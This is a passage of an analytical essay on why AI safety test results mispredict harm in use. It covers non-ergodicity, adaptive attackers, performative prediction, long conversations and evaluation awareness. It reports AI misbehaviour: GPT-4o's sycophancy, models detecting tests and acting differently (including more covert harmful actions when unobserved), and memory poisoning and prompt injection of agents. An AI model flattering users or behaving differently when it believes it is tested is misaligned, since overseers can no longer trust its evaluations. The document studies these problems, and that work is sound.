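Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, compare this game with a version in which every round adds 50 cents or subtracts 40 cents, however much the player has. In that version, the average gain across players is 5 cents a round, and a single player also earns an average of 5 cents a round in the long run. The two games use the same coin and differ only in how one round's result carries over to the next. In the multiplying game, the logarithm of the player's money changes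 by one of two fixed amounts each round, so a single player's average growth rate settles in the long run at a loss of about 5% a round.

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), Baumann, Noorani and colleagues used a standard training algorithm to learn what share of its money to stake in the multiplying game. They then ran the resulting strategy 100 times for 1,000 rounds, starting from 100 each time. The mean result was 115 and the median was 0.00025. When they trained the algorithm on the logarithm of its money instead, the median rose to 5,645. The best stake by that measure is a quarter of the money, which makes the typical player's money grow by 0.6% a round. Any stake above half makes it shrink.

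They also played the first strategy a million times, and the mean rose from 115 to about 48,000. The smaller sample had missed the rare runs that account for most of the mean. A safety test can go wrong in the same way when harm multiplies. Suppose an assistant puts 100 wrong entries into the records of each firm that uses it. Each day, there is an equal chance that people copy the errors, increasing their number by 50%, or that staff correct 40% of them. After 100 days, the errors have almost disappeared at a typical firm, but the average across all firms is more than 13,000 wrong entries, assuming no firm runs out of records to corrupt.

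In this example, a regulator who wants the total number of errors needs the ensemble average, and would be badly misled by following a few typical firms. A firm that wants to know what will probably happen to its own records needs the typical path. The formula for H gives the regulator's figure, provided the developer has tested enough firms to see the rare disasters.

### Users with different risks

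Averages can also disagree when nothing changes over time. Suppose that an assistant has a failure rate of 0.1% and that 100,000 people each use it 100 times. The failures might be spread evenly, or they might all fall on a small group, such as people with kidney disease who get doses meant for healthy adults:

| | Everyone has a rate of 0.1% | One user in 100 has a rate of 10%, the rest zero |
|---|---|---|
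| Expected failures | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Users harmed at least once | about 9,500 | about 1,000 |
| Failures per harmed user | about 1 | about 10 |

The ensemble average is 0.1% in both columns. In the second, a single user's time average is either 10% or zero, however long that person uses the assistant. The process is therefore not ergodic, although it is stationary. *Origin of exponential growth in nonlinear reaction networks* explains that a stationary distribution can be a weighted mixture of other stationary distributions that do not overlap, and that it is ergodic only if it cannot be split in this way.

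Peters and Werner (2017), in *A recipe for irreproducible results*, use the term strong ergodicity breaking for cases where a system starts in one of several regions that it can never leave, so its time average depends on which region it starts in. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that may work in either a small town or a big city, with different chances of destruction in each. A route chosen for the average of the two places may be a poor choice in both.

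Whether the concentration of failures affects H depends on how damage adds up when the same person is harmed repeatedly. Ten wrong doses given to one patient may do more than ten times the damage of a single wrong dose, or less than ten times if the patient stops trusting the assistant after the second. Either way, a regulator who sees only the 0.1% average cannot tell that one group faces a hundred times that risk.

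A test can detect whether the risk is concentrated in a few users or spread evenly only if it includes several prompts from each user. With one prompt from each of 10,000 users, the developer would expect ten failures either way. With ten prompts from each, the developer would expect 100 failures either way, but about 26 users would have more than one failure if the risk is concentrated, compared with fewer than one on average if it is even. The prompts also have to come from real users or good imitations of them, because a test writer who has never thought of kidney disease will not include it in the prompts.

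Watching a single deployment for longer doesn't solve the problem. Peters and Werner simulated a researcher who measures a quantity, keeps a running average, and stops when the average has almost stopped moving. The quantity was a random walk, so the average had no fixed value to settle on, but it still became smoother because each new measurement had less weight. In four repetitions, the researcher would have stopped at four different values, each of which looked reliable. A failure rate can't wander as far as a random walk because it stays between 0 and 100%, but a steady running average at one hospital is still weak evidence about the failure rate at another.

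### Peters and his critics

Ole Peters, a physicist, has argued that economists use the wrong average. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2010) uses the example of a lottery in which someone tosses a coin until it lands on heads. It pays $1 if heads comes up on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. The expected payment is infinite, yet people rarely offer more than $10 for a ticket. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli explained this by assuming that an extra dollar means less to someone who is already rich, and he averaged the logarithm of wealth instead. Peters reaches almost the same formula without assuming anything about psychology, by calculating how fast one player's wealth would grow over repeated lotteries.

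He argues that the ensemble average is meaningful only when many participants share their winnings and losses, or when it happens to equal the time average. Neither is true for an individual buying a lottery ticket. By this reasoning, the failure rate across all users is meaningful for an insurer, or for a developer that compensates everyone its system harms, because they pay for the whole group. It is less meaningful for a user who bears the harm alone.

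Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, showed that the order of averaging matters. Averaging over infinitely many copies of an investment with average growth μ and volatility σ gives a growth rate of μ, while following one copy forever gives μ − σ²/2. With μ at 5% and σ at 45%, the average over copies grows by 5% per period, but a single investor eventually loses about 5% per period. Chance dominates for roughly the first 75 periods, so an investor with a short record could not tell which rate applies. Peters also notes an exception, due to the engineer John Kelly, in which a gambler receives a dollar to bet every week and never reinvests the winnings. This gambler should maximize the ordinary expected value, because the results add up instead of multiplying.

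*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) extends the criticism to expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. It constructs a gamble in which expected utility rises by 5% a round, but any one gambler's utility falls by about 5% a round in the long run.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory never assumed ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions over outcomes, and it can apply to a single decision by one person. Nobody has to receive the expected value, and the theory's classic justifications do not involve averages over time, people or imaginary universes. They point out that whenever people make a decision under uncertainty, they imagine outcomes that never happen.

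They also criticize average growth rate as a criterion for choosing between gambles. Suppose someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. Process A divides the money by 1,000 each round, leaving a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies it by ten each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of multiplying it by 10^−200,000, which wipes it out. Process B ends with $10 million more than 99.9% of the time, but A has the higher average growth rate, because that rate averages logarithms and the logarithm of the rare loss is enormous. Practically everyone would choose B. A long-run growth rate can be a bad guide to three rounds, and most people who use an AI system will also use it for a limited time.

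A more important objection for AI harms is that growth rates are defined only for quantities, and many harms, such as an injury or a humiliation, are not quantities that grow.

*The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Ford and Kay, 2023) describes Peters's programme as a traditional method, growth optimisation, with a new metaphysical justification. Concern for the long run also doesn't lead to a single rule. For a bet that wins 60% of the time and pays even money, staking everything maximises the ordinary expected value, while staking 20% maximises the growth rate. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides the average growth by its variability, and by that measure the best stake is zero.

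Some experimental evidence supports Peters. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) found that people's willingness to take risks changed with the type of gamble, roughly as growth maximization predicts. Doctor and colleagues, commenting on an early version, objected that the analysis treated each choice as if its result were paid out immediately, when participants made 312 choices per session and were paid according to only ten, drawn at random. They suggested that participants may simply have been more cautious in the multiplying game because its odds were harder to work out.

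For forecasting harm, Doctor and colleagues are right that an expected value does not require ergodicity. The true totals for the delivery robot and for the firms with lost records are ordinary expected values. But Peters's distinction affects what a developer should report. An expected total doesn't show that 71% of firms will lose their records within a year, or that one user in a hundred will suffer all the failures. A developer can include these figures in a forecast without settling how people ought to choose between gambles.

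### Does non-ergodicity make prediction impossible?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human beings and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the inputs a system meets in use will always differ from those in its training and testing. If they are right, a low error rate in testing guarantees nothing about future performance. They make this claim as part of a larger argument that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

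The last step is correct, and Kaur's example of failures hidden among untested inputs shows the same thing. But Landgrebe and Smith treat non-ergodicity and distribution shift as one problem, although either can occur without the other. The assistant that fails only for people with kidney disease is non-ergodic even though its users and inputs never change. A test on a random sample of those users gives the right failure rate for the whole group, and therefore the right total number of failures.

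Some shifts are predictable. If flu raises the share of medical questions every winter, a developer can reweight the old test before the season starts, as long as only the mix of questions changes. The robot on the direct route also changes over time, since fewer copies are working after each trip, but its expected total is easy to calculate.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this reply. They discuss the multiplying coin game and warn that its simple regularity does not carry over to real complex systems. The pandemic partly supports them, because earlier records could not have shown how sharply sepsis alerts would rise. But Epic's figures for the second version of its model held up fairly well at new sites after local adjustment, so the claim that prediction across a change can never work is too strong.

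They also concede that partial models of complex systems exist, and name language models as an example. They consider it impossible to model a complex system's total behaviour, but predicting a failure rate requires much less. A developer who expects a completely new kind of input can still limit the forecast's error if there is reason to think such inputs will stay rare. The photographs of medicine labels were such a case, although the resulting range may be too wide to be useful.

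### Risk measures for systems that run indefinitely

An expected value gives the same weight to a thousand small losses as to one loss a thousand times larger. Financial analysts often also use a risk measure, a formula that summarizes in one number how bad a range of possible outcomes could be. A common one is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen percentage of outcomes, counting from the worst. Suppose an agent's mistakes cost a firm $1,000 on 99 days out of 100 and $1 million on the other. The average cost is about $11,000 a day, but the CVaR for the worst 5% of days is about $201,000.

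Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, ask which risk measures suit an agent that operates forever while its environment changes. They set two requirements. The agent must be able to calculate its risk from a limited memory, and new observations must keep affecting the result. They argue that neither of the usual types meets both:

- A static measure assesses the total outcome at a fixed date. If the date is infinitely far away, the calculation needs an infinite memory, and if it is not, nothing that happens after it counts.
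- A nested measure works backwards, building today's risk from tomorrow's, tomorrow's from the next day's, and so on. This keeps its judgements consistent over time, which also prevents later evidence from changing which of two outcomes it ranks as riskier.

Their alternative, an ergodic risk measure, needs only observations from a recent stretch of time and allows the ranking to change. One example is the long-run average of the CVaR at each step. They tested it on a simple task in which an agent can move between two states with different rewards. The agent switched to the safer state when the researchers made it more cautious, and it found the better state again after they changed the rewards.

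The method is more limited than its name may suggest. Rojas and Lee assume that the process is ergodic within each environment, but not across a change from one environment to another. An agent can therefore use the measure to adjust its risk estimate after a change, but not to predict what the change will bring. The measure also covers only one step at a time. In the example with the $1 million losses, the figure would be the same whether the bad days were spread out or consecutive, even for a firm that could survive one such day but not three in a row.

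Baumann and colleagues (2026) review three other methods, which train agents to do well along a single history instead of on average. One learns a transformation like the logarithm from data, another adds the long-run growth rate to the training objective, and the third makes the agent face the same decision many times within one training episode. All three found better strategies for the multiplying coin game, but researchers have so far tried them only in relatively simple simulated tasks. The review also lists as an open problem finding a sound way to measure how far a process departs from ergodicity.

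## When use changes the inputs, the users or the system

Sometimes releasing an AI system changes its inputs, its users or the system itself, whereas the flu season and the pandemic would have changed the inputs without any release. Attackers look for whatever the system fails to block, ordinary users begin to confide in it, and developers train the next version on the results. Tests before release use inputs from before these changes.

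### Attackers who respond to a filter

Suppose a developer adds a filter to block harmful requests, and it stops every attack of type A but none of type B. If 99% of the attacks in the test are type A and 1% are type B, the measured failure rate is 1%. If half of the attacks after release are type B, the failure rate rises to 50%, even though the filter has not changed.

This is covariate shift, and the developer could use importance weighting to predict the 50% correctly if they knew the new mix. But the new mix depends on which type the filter stops. If the filter had stopped type B and let type A through, attackers would have had little reason to change.

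The change can be fast. Suppose that each day a tenth of the attackers whose attempts failed switch to the other type, while those who succeeded don't switch. Then 53% of attempts get through after seven days and 96% after 30 days. Success may also attract more attackers, which raises N_t, the number of uses in the formula for H. If attempts had doubled by the seventh day, the harm that day would be about 105 times the harm predicted from the test.

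Reporting a separate failure rate for each type of attack helps, because the 100% rate for type B doesn't depend on how common type B is. But these rates cover only the types that someone thought to test. Attackers may not need a new type, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can be enough.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that this is generally true of systems that exploit past patterns. The harder a system exploits them, the more reason other people have to break them. Job applicants rewrite their résumés to suit screening software, institutions revise their rules, and pricing algorithms that learn against one another can settle on prices above the competitive level. Trivedi and colleagues think developers can foresee the kind of adaptation but not its details, and recommend tests with opponents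 that adapt. Such tests would reveal type B sooner but wouldn't show how many attackers will use it.

### Performative prediction

A branch of machine learning called performative prediction studies shifts that a model causes. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, trace the framework to work by Perdomo and colleagues in 2020. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people are using that model. The performative risk is the expected loss under that distribution:

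PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z, θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

If the loss ℓ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, PR(θ) is the failure rate in use. The parameters appear twice, because the model both produces the outputs and influences the inputs. A test before release can only use data from the time of an older model, θ_old:

test rate = the average of ℓ(z, θ) over data z drawn from D(θ_old)

For the filter, the test rate is 1% and the performative risk is 50%.

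Developers usually respond to such shifts by retraining the model on new data, releasing it and repeating the process. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that it brings about gives the same model again. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes the videos with high predictions. Suppose people would watch one video for 2 minutes on its merits, and each predicted minute adds b minutes through promotion. After each round of retraining,

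next prediction = 2 + b × current prediction

In this example, people watch for 2 + bp minutes when the model predicts p minutes. If b = 0.5 and the model first predicts 2 minutes, people watch for 3. The retrained model predicts 3, and people watch for 3.5. With further retraining, the predicted and actual times both approach 4 minutes. If b = 1.2, the predictions rise from 2 to 4.4, 7.3 and 10.7 minutes, and they keep rising with each retraining.

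The general condition has the same form. Perdomo and colleagues' result, as Lee and Zrnic restate it, is that retraining converges if

k = ε × β / μ < 1

Here ε is how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, β is how much a change in the data alters the direction of training, and μ is how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. After each round of retraining, the model is at most k times as far from the stable model as it was before. In the video example, k equals b.

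Hardt shows that retraining can converge even when the feedback is strong, if some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. The developer adds a penalty δ for large predictions, which divides the right-hand side of the video equation by 1 + δ. With b = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the predictions settle at 6.7 minutes, while people watch for 10. The predictions are a third too low, but they still rank the videos by merit if promotion affects every video equally.

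Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback. In the unpenalised example with b = 0.5, the prediction rises by 1 minute and then by half a minute, and the ratio of the second change to the first is b. This method needs two rounds of retraining after release, so it can't help with the first forecast. It also fails if the world is changing for other reasons.

Lee and Zrnic study that mixture of causes. In their setup, a share α of the data comes from an outside source that the model doesn't affect, and the rest responds to the model. The factor k then becomes (1 − α) × k, so a k of 1.2 falls to 0.9 if a quarter of the data comes from outside. Outside data make it easier for retraining to catch up, but the stable model moves whenever the outside source changes. The extra loss from always being one step behind the stable model grows with the total distance it moves.

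Attackers can defeat retraining. For example, a filter might be able to block only one of two types of attack at a time, and its developer might retrain it each month on the previous month's attempts. If every attacker switches type whenever a new filter appears, each filter will block every attack in the latest data but none of the new ones. The condition on k rules this case out because it requires a small change in the model to cause only a small change in the data. A filter that chose at random which type to block on each attempt would do worse on last month's data, missing half of the attacks, but it would still stop half of the new ones.

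The theorem also requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere and has a single lowest point. Neural networks generally don't have such a loss. Even a stable model can cause harm. It is the best model for the data that its use produces, but a different model might have led to better data.

A trial on existing users can also be misleading. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, analyse predictions that influence both an app's current users and the wider population. In the worst case, current users' behaviour makes the predictions come true, while the wider population's behaviour makes them false.

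### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also passed its safety tests, which mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and replies on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old version, and they seemed to like it. None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more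 weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to a training signal, added in the update, that was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this change and others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also relied on ratings, preferences and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

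The model was sycophantic from its first day, so this failure didn't require a shift in the inputs. A test of sycophancy could have found the problem before release. The behaviour arose through feedback from use, and OpenAI failed to stop it because its tests had a gap.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned trials with volunteers before some releases and gave hands-on testing more weight, but warned that its tests would not catch everything. In 2026 it paused an internal long-running model after limited use revealed behaviour that its tests had missed. Neither account of the GPT-4o update gives the share of replies that were sycophantic, so outsiders can't estimate the harm it did.

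### Safeguards in long conversations

In a conversation, the input x for each reply is the whole history, including the system's own earlier replies, so the system partly determines its later inputs. A test made of single messages contains no long histories, so the developer can't reweight it to represent them, just as reweighting couldn't represent the photographs of medicine labels.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later it might give an answer that breaks its own rules. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found that three open models also gave fewer safe replies as a simulated hostile user kept pressing them.

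Most users are not hostile, but they may reveal distress gradually. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested whether this changes the response. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks and nine sets of five cues pointing to depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. One cue, for example, was a passing remark about not sleeping well. The user gave all five cues in the last message, or one cue in every fifth message. Two of the support workers decided how strongly an assistant should respond in each case, from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside. Their expectations were almost the same for both versions. These are the shares of conversations in which the models met that standard:

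| Model | Five cues in one message | Five cues spread over 21 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

A developer who tested GPT-5.5 only on single messages would measure a failure rate of 41%. If four in five distressed users revealed their troubles gradually, the failure rate in use would be about 86% (0.2 × 41% + 0.8 × 97%).

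The support workers set a demanding standard. GPT-5.5 suggested support or went further in 71% of the conversations with scattered cues, but the workers usually expected something firmer than a suggestion. A Claude model graded the replies, which might have favoured the two Claude models tested, though its grades agreed closely with a human rater's on 80 replies. Peart and colleagues also ran the models without the safeguards that companies add to their products, and with a scripted user who never responded to a model's concern.

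One such safeguard in ChatGPT is the safety summary, a short note about earlier signs of serious risk that the model can consult in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in internal tests of updates to ChatGPT, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The announcement gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The work also concerns acute danger, whereas Peart and colleagues chose cues that each fell short of a crisis.

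### Small effects over many uses

Some harms may build up even if every reply is acceptable. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a user who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible interpretation. Over many sessions, the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and keep offering them, until the user finds other views harder to consider. A grader who reads the replies one at a time would flag none of them, so the test would give r = 0 and the formula for H would predict no harm.

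They present this as a scenario to investigate and don't claim that it is common. Repeated use can also help people, for example by making them feel less lonely for a while. The harms of repeated use are hard to measure because no single reply will show a gradual change in a user, and because the user's own circumstances affect both what they ask and what happens to them. Peart and colleagues cite a four-week study of 981 people in which those who used an assistant more each day reported more loneliness, but this may be because people who are already lonely use assistants more.

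Experiments that assign people to different assistants avoid this problem. Peart and colleagues describe one in which 1,364 American adults took part for three weeks. Those given a deliberately sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. This suggests that reliance can grow within weeks, though it doesn't establish that the advice harmed them.

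Neither study shows what happens over a year. Suppose a week's use raises a person's score on a 100-point scale of dependence by 0.1 points. If the weekly increases add up, the score will be 5.2 points higher after a year. If half of the accumulated increase fades each week, the total never exceeds 0.2 points. If each week's increase is 5% larger than the last, because people who depend on an assistant use it more, the score rises by about 23 points in a year. A test of single replies can't distinguish these cases. Even in a four-week study, the first and last would be hard to tell apart, because the scores would rise by 0.40 and 0.43 points.

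### Systems that change after the test

A system can change even if its users and inputs stay the same. Many assistants now have persistent memory, which stores information from one session and retrieves it in later ones. Two people can send the same message and get different replies because of what the system has stored about them. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that an attacker can plant false or malicious content in a system's memory, and that the system may later treat it as established knowledge. A mistake that would have ended with one conversation can therefore affect many later ones. Memory can also improve safety, which is the aim of OpenAI's safety summaries. Developers have to run sequences of sessions to test either effect. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend such tests, along with rules for when to suspend memory updates.

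Developers also replace the model itself. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year before it published its account of the sycophancy problem. A test result applies only to the version tested, but at least the developer can test each new version before releasing it.

Continual learning, in which a model's parameters keep changing while people use it, would remove that opportunity. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from corrections. Some users object to its refusals, many with legitimate reasons, so it gradually learns to refuse less often. After six months, the original test results no longer describe the model. A developer can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful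 pattern from a model's parameters. When the initiative published this in January 2026, it considered continual learning at scale still far off for the leading models.

Its proposals include keeping detailed logs of what a model learns and separating the parts of the model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn. It also suggests drift bounds, which require a new evaluation whenever the model differs too much from the version evaluators tested.

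Such bounds depend on which versions of the model are compared. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, and each day's learning raises its odds of complying by 2%. Detecting the next day's rise to 1.02% with 80% power would take about 4 million prompts for each version. After 180 days, though, the model complies with about 26% of harmful requests. Comparing each version with the previous day's would almost always miss the change. Detecting the difference between the original model and the model after 30 days would take only about 3,400 prompts for each.

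An update can also change a model's parameters a lot without affecting safety, or change them slightly and damage it badly, so limiting only the size of the change may miss harmful updates. The initiative suggests checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still in place, but it notes that mature tools for tracking such changes do not yet exist. Developers can also test the model's behaviour continuously, but if the model learns from the test conversations, it may learn to pass the tests instead of learning to behave safely.

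## When the model behaves differently because it is being tested

A model can treat test conversations differently from real ones without having learned from them. Leading language models can often tell that a request is a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Some of them then behave differently, so the test may measure behaviour that users will rarely see.

### Why more prompts do not help

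Every input has two parts, a task u and a setting c. The setting is whatever distinguishes a test from real use, such as exam-like wording or a company that exists only in the prompt. The chance of failure is p(u, c). Even if a developer chooses tasks in the same proportions as users do, c is "test" for every prompt in the evaluation distribution and "use" for every prompt in the deployment distribution, so the two distributions have no input in common. Importance weighting would then require dividing by zero for all of the traffic, compared with only 5% for the photographs of medicine labels. The total-variation bound allows any failure rate up to 100%.

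Suppose the assistant in the running example fails on 0.29% of prompts in tests and 0.58% in use. Testing a million prompts instead of 10,000 would narrow the 95% interval from 0.19–0.42% to 0.28–0.30%, but the developer's estimate would still be about half the failure rate in use.

The size of the error depends on how well the model tells the settings apart and on how much difference that makes to its behaviour. Let a_test be the share of test inputs that the model treats as tests, and a_use the share of real inputs that it treats as tests. Let f_T be its failure rate when it believes it is in a test, and f_U its failure rate otherwise. If nothing else differs between the settings, then

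test rate − rate in use = (a_test − a_use) × (f_T − f_U)

If a model recognizes every test but behaves the same regardless, its recognition causes no prediction error. Most published figures cover only how often models recognize tests, not how much recognition changes their behavior.

### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Williams and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who proposed deployment simulation, measured recognition in three ways, using transcripts from GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to read each transcript and decide whether it came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend), and more broadly for reasoning about how someone might be grading or overseeing it. These are some of the results:

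| Source of the transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Model wrote that it was in an alignment test | Model reasoned about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating on the scoring) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
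| AIME, a mathematics benchmark | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, a private question set | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

The first column shows what a model can work out when asked, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It is weak evidence of what the model considers unprompted. On the mathematics problems, the detector labelled almost every transcript a test, but the model reasoned about grading in only one run out of 70. The detector also mislabelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. In most of these, users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments, so a_use isn't zero either.

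This ability has been growing for some time. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which nine leading models sorted 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. All nine guessed "test" too often. Chinese models have the ability too. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of evaluation awareness by Neo Research, a Singapore safety laboratory.

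For the newest models, the rates depend heavily on the definition. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the model, used a stricter measure in its own tests. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activations reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how much the model's sense of being tested had affected a real choice. By this measure, 43% of transcripts were above Anthropic's threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). Anthropic did not report whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have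 made, or by how much, so neither figure can be used to correct a failure rate.

A test that finds no failures might contain little evidence about how a model behaves in real use. If the assistant treated 96% of its 10,000 test prompts as tests, only 400 would show how it behaves when it takes a request to be real. Even if none of those 400 led to the fatal advice, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.75%, or 75,000 cases a day, instead of the 3,000 calculated from all 10,000 prompts. This assumes that the 400 prompts resemble the rest, but they may well be the blandest in the set.

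A developer does not always know which prompts the model recognised as tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that an earlier Mythos model behaved as if it recognised tests while its written reasoning showed no sign of this. The number of times a model mentions being tested is therefore best read as a minimum for how often it recognises a test.

Models can also come to recognize tests without being trained to. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks o3 through a stage of training meant only to improve its abilities. In alignment tests, the share of runs in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment tasks. In real use, reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agents and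 about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

### A comparison of tests with real coding sessions

Measuring the gap requires comparing the same behaviour in tests and in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this for six models at OpenAI. They studied what agents do when they come across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in the middle of a long task. They took test cases from a safety evaluation about respecting warnings, and similar situations from de-identified records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They then counted how often the agent made the right decision in each setting.

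All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report on the study. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions, depending on the model, agents wrote that they suspected they were being tested.

In those figures, the largest possible difference in recognition is 83.7 − 4.6, or about 79 points. By a rough calculation with the formula, recognition alone could produce the 37.4-point gap only if an agent that suspected a test succeeded at least 47 points less often than one that didn't. Hsu and Arnesen found a better explanation in what the agents thought the test was measuring. Runs succeeded 61.3% of the time when the agent correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when it guessed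 that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its materials, compared with 46.1% overall.

When an agent wrongly suspects planted instructions, this naturally leads to the wrong action, because the agent should then distrust text it finds during its task, including a genuine warning.

These percentages show only an association, because an oddly written scenario might cause both the wrong guess and the failure. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the agent about the test. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one moved the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The first result is weaker than it looks if most agents already suspected a test, since they would have learned nothing new. The second is good evidence that beliefs about the objective can change behaviour.

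Wrong guesses may not account for the whole gap. If 46.1% is typical of the six models, success in real use averaged between 56% and 84%. Runs with the correct guess succeeded 61.3% of the time, which is within that range but could still be well below the true average. Hsu and Arnesen caution that their matching of test cases to real sessions is approximate and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. The matching matters most because test writers tend to pick difficult situations. If real warnings are plainer or easier to obey, some of the gap would exist even for a model that never suspected it was being tested.

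### Why the ranking of models still held

In a December 2026 account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI says that models with better scores on this test tended to do better in real use. A test can rank models correctly even when all its rates are wrong. For example, if every model scored 20 points lower in the test than in use, the order would be the same.

The gaps weren't equal, though. Suppose one model succeeds 50% of the time in the test and 62% in use, a gap of 12 points, while another succeeds 45% of the time in the test and 75% in use, a gap of 30. The test then ranks them in the wrong order. The real differences between these six models seem to have been large enough that the test usually ranked them correctly. The models that most often stated a wrong objective had the largest gaps, so a new model that guesses the wrong objective more often than its predecessor could appear less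 safe even if its behaviour in use had not changed.

A reliable ranking is enough to choose between two versions of a model, but the formula for H requires the failure rate itself.

### Errors in both directions

Other experiments found the opposite of Hsu and Arnesen's result, with models behaving better when they believed they were being tested. Hobbhahn (2025) described one in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work that his organisation, Apollo Research, had done with OpenAI. The model took more covert harmful actions when the researchers removed passages about being tested from its written reasoning, and fewer when they inserted such passages.

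*WARP* (2026) measured a similar effect in agents that operate a web browser. In its 4,608 runs, across six models and four benchmarks, an attacker hid instructions in a web page and the test counted how often the agent followed them. When asked, the models classified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as tests. On one benchmark, adding a line that identified the task as an evaluation cut the attackers' success rate by 10.9 percentage points. An unrelated line of the same length had no such effect, which rules out the added length as the cause.

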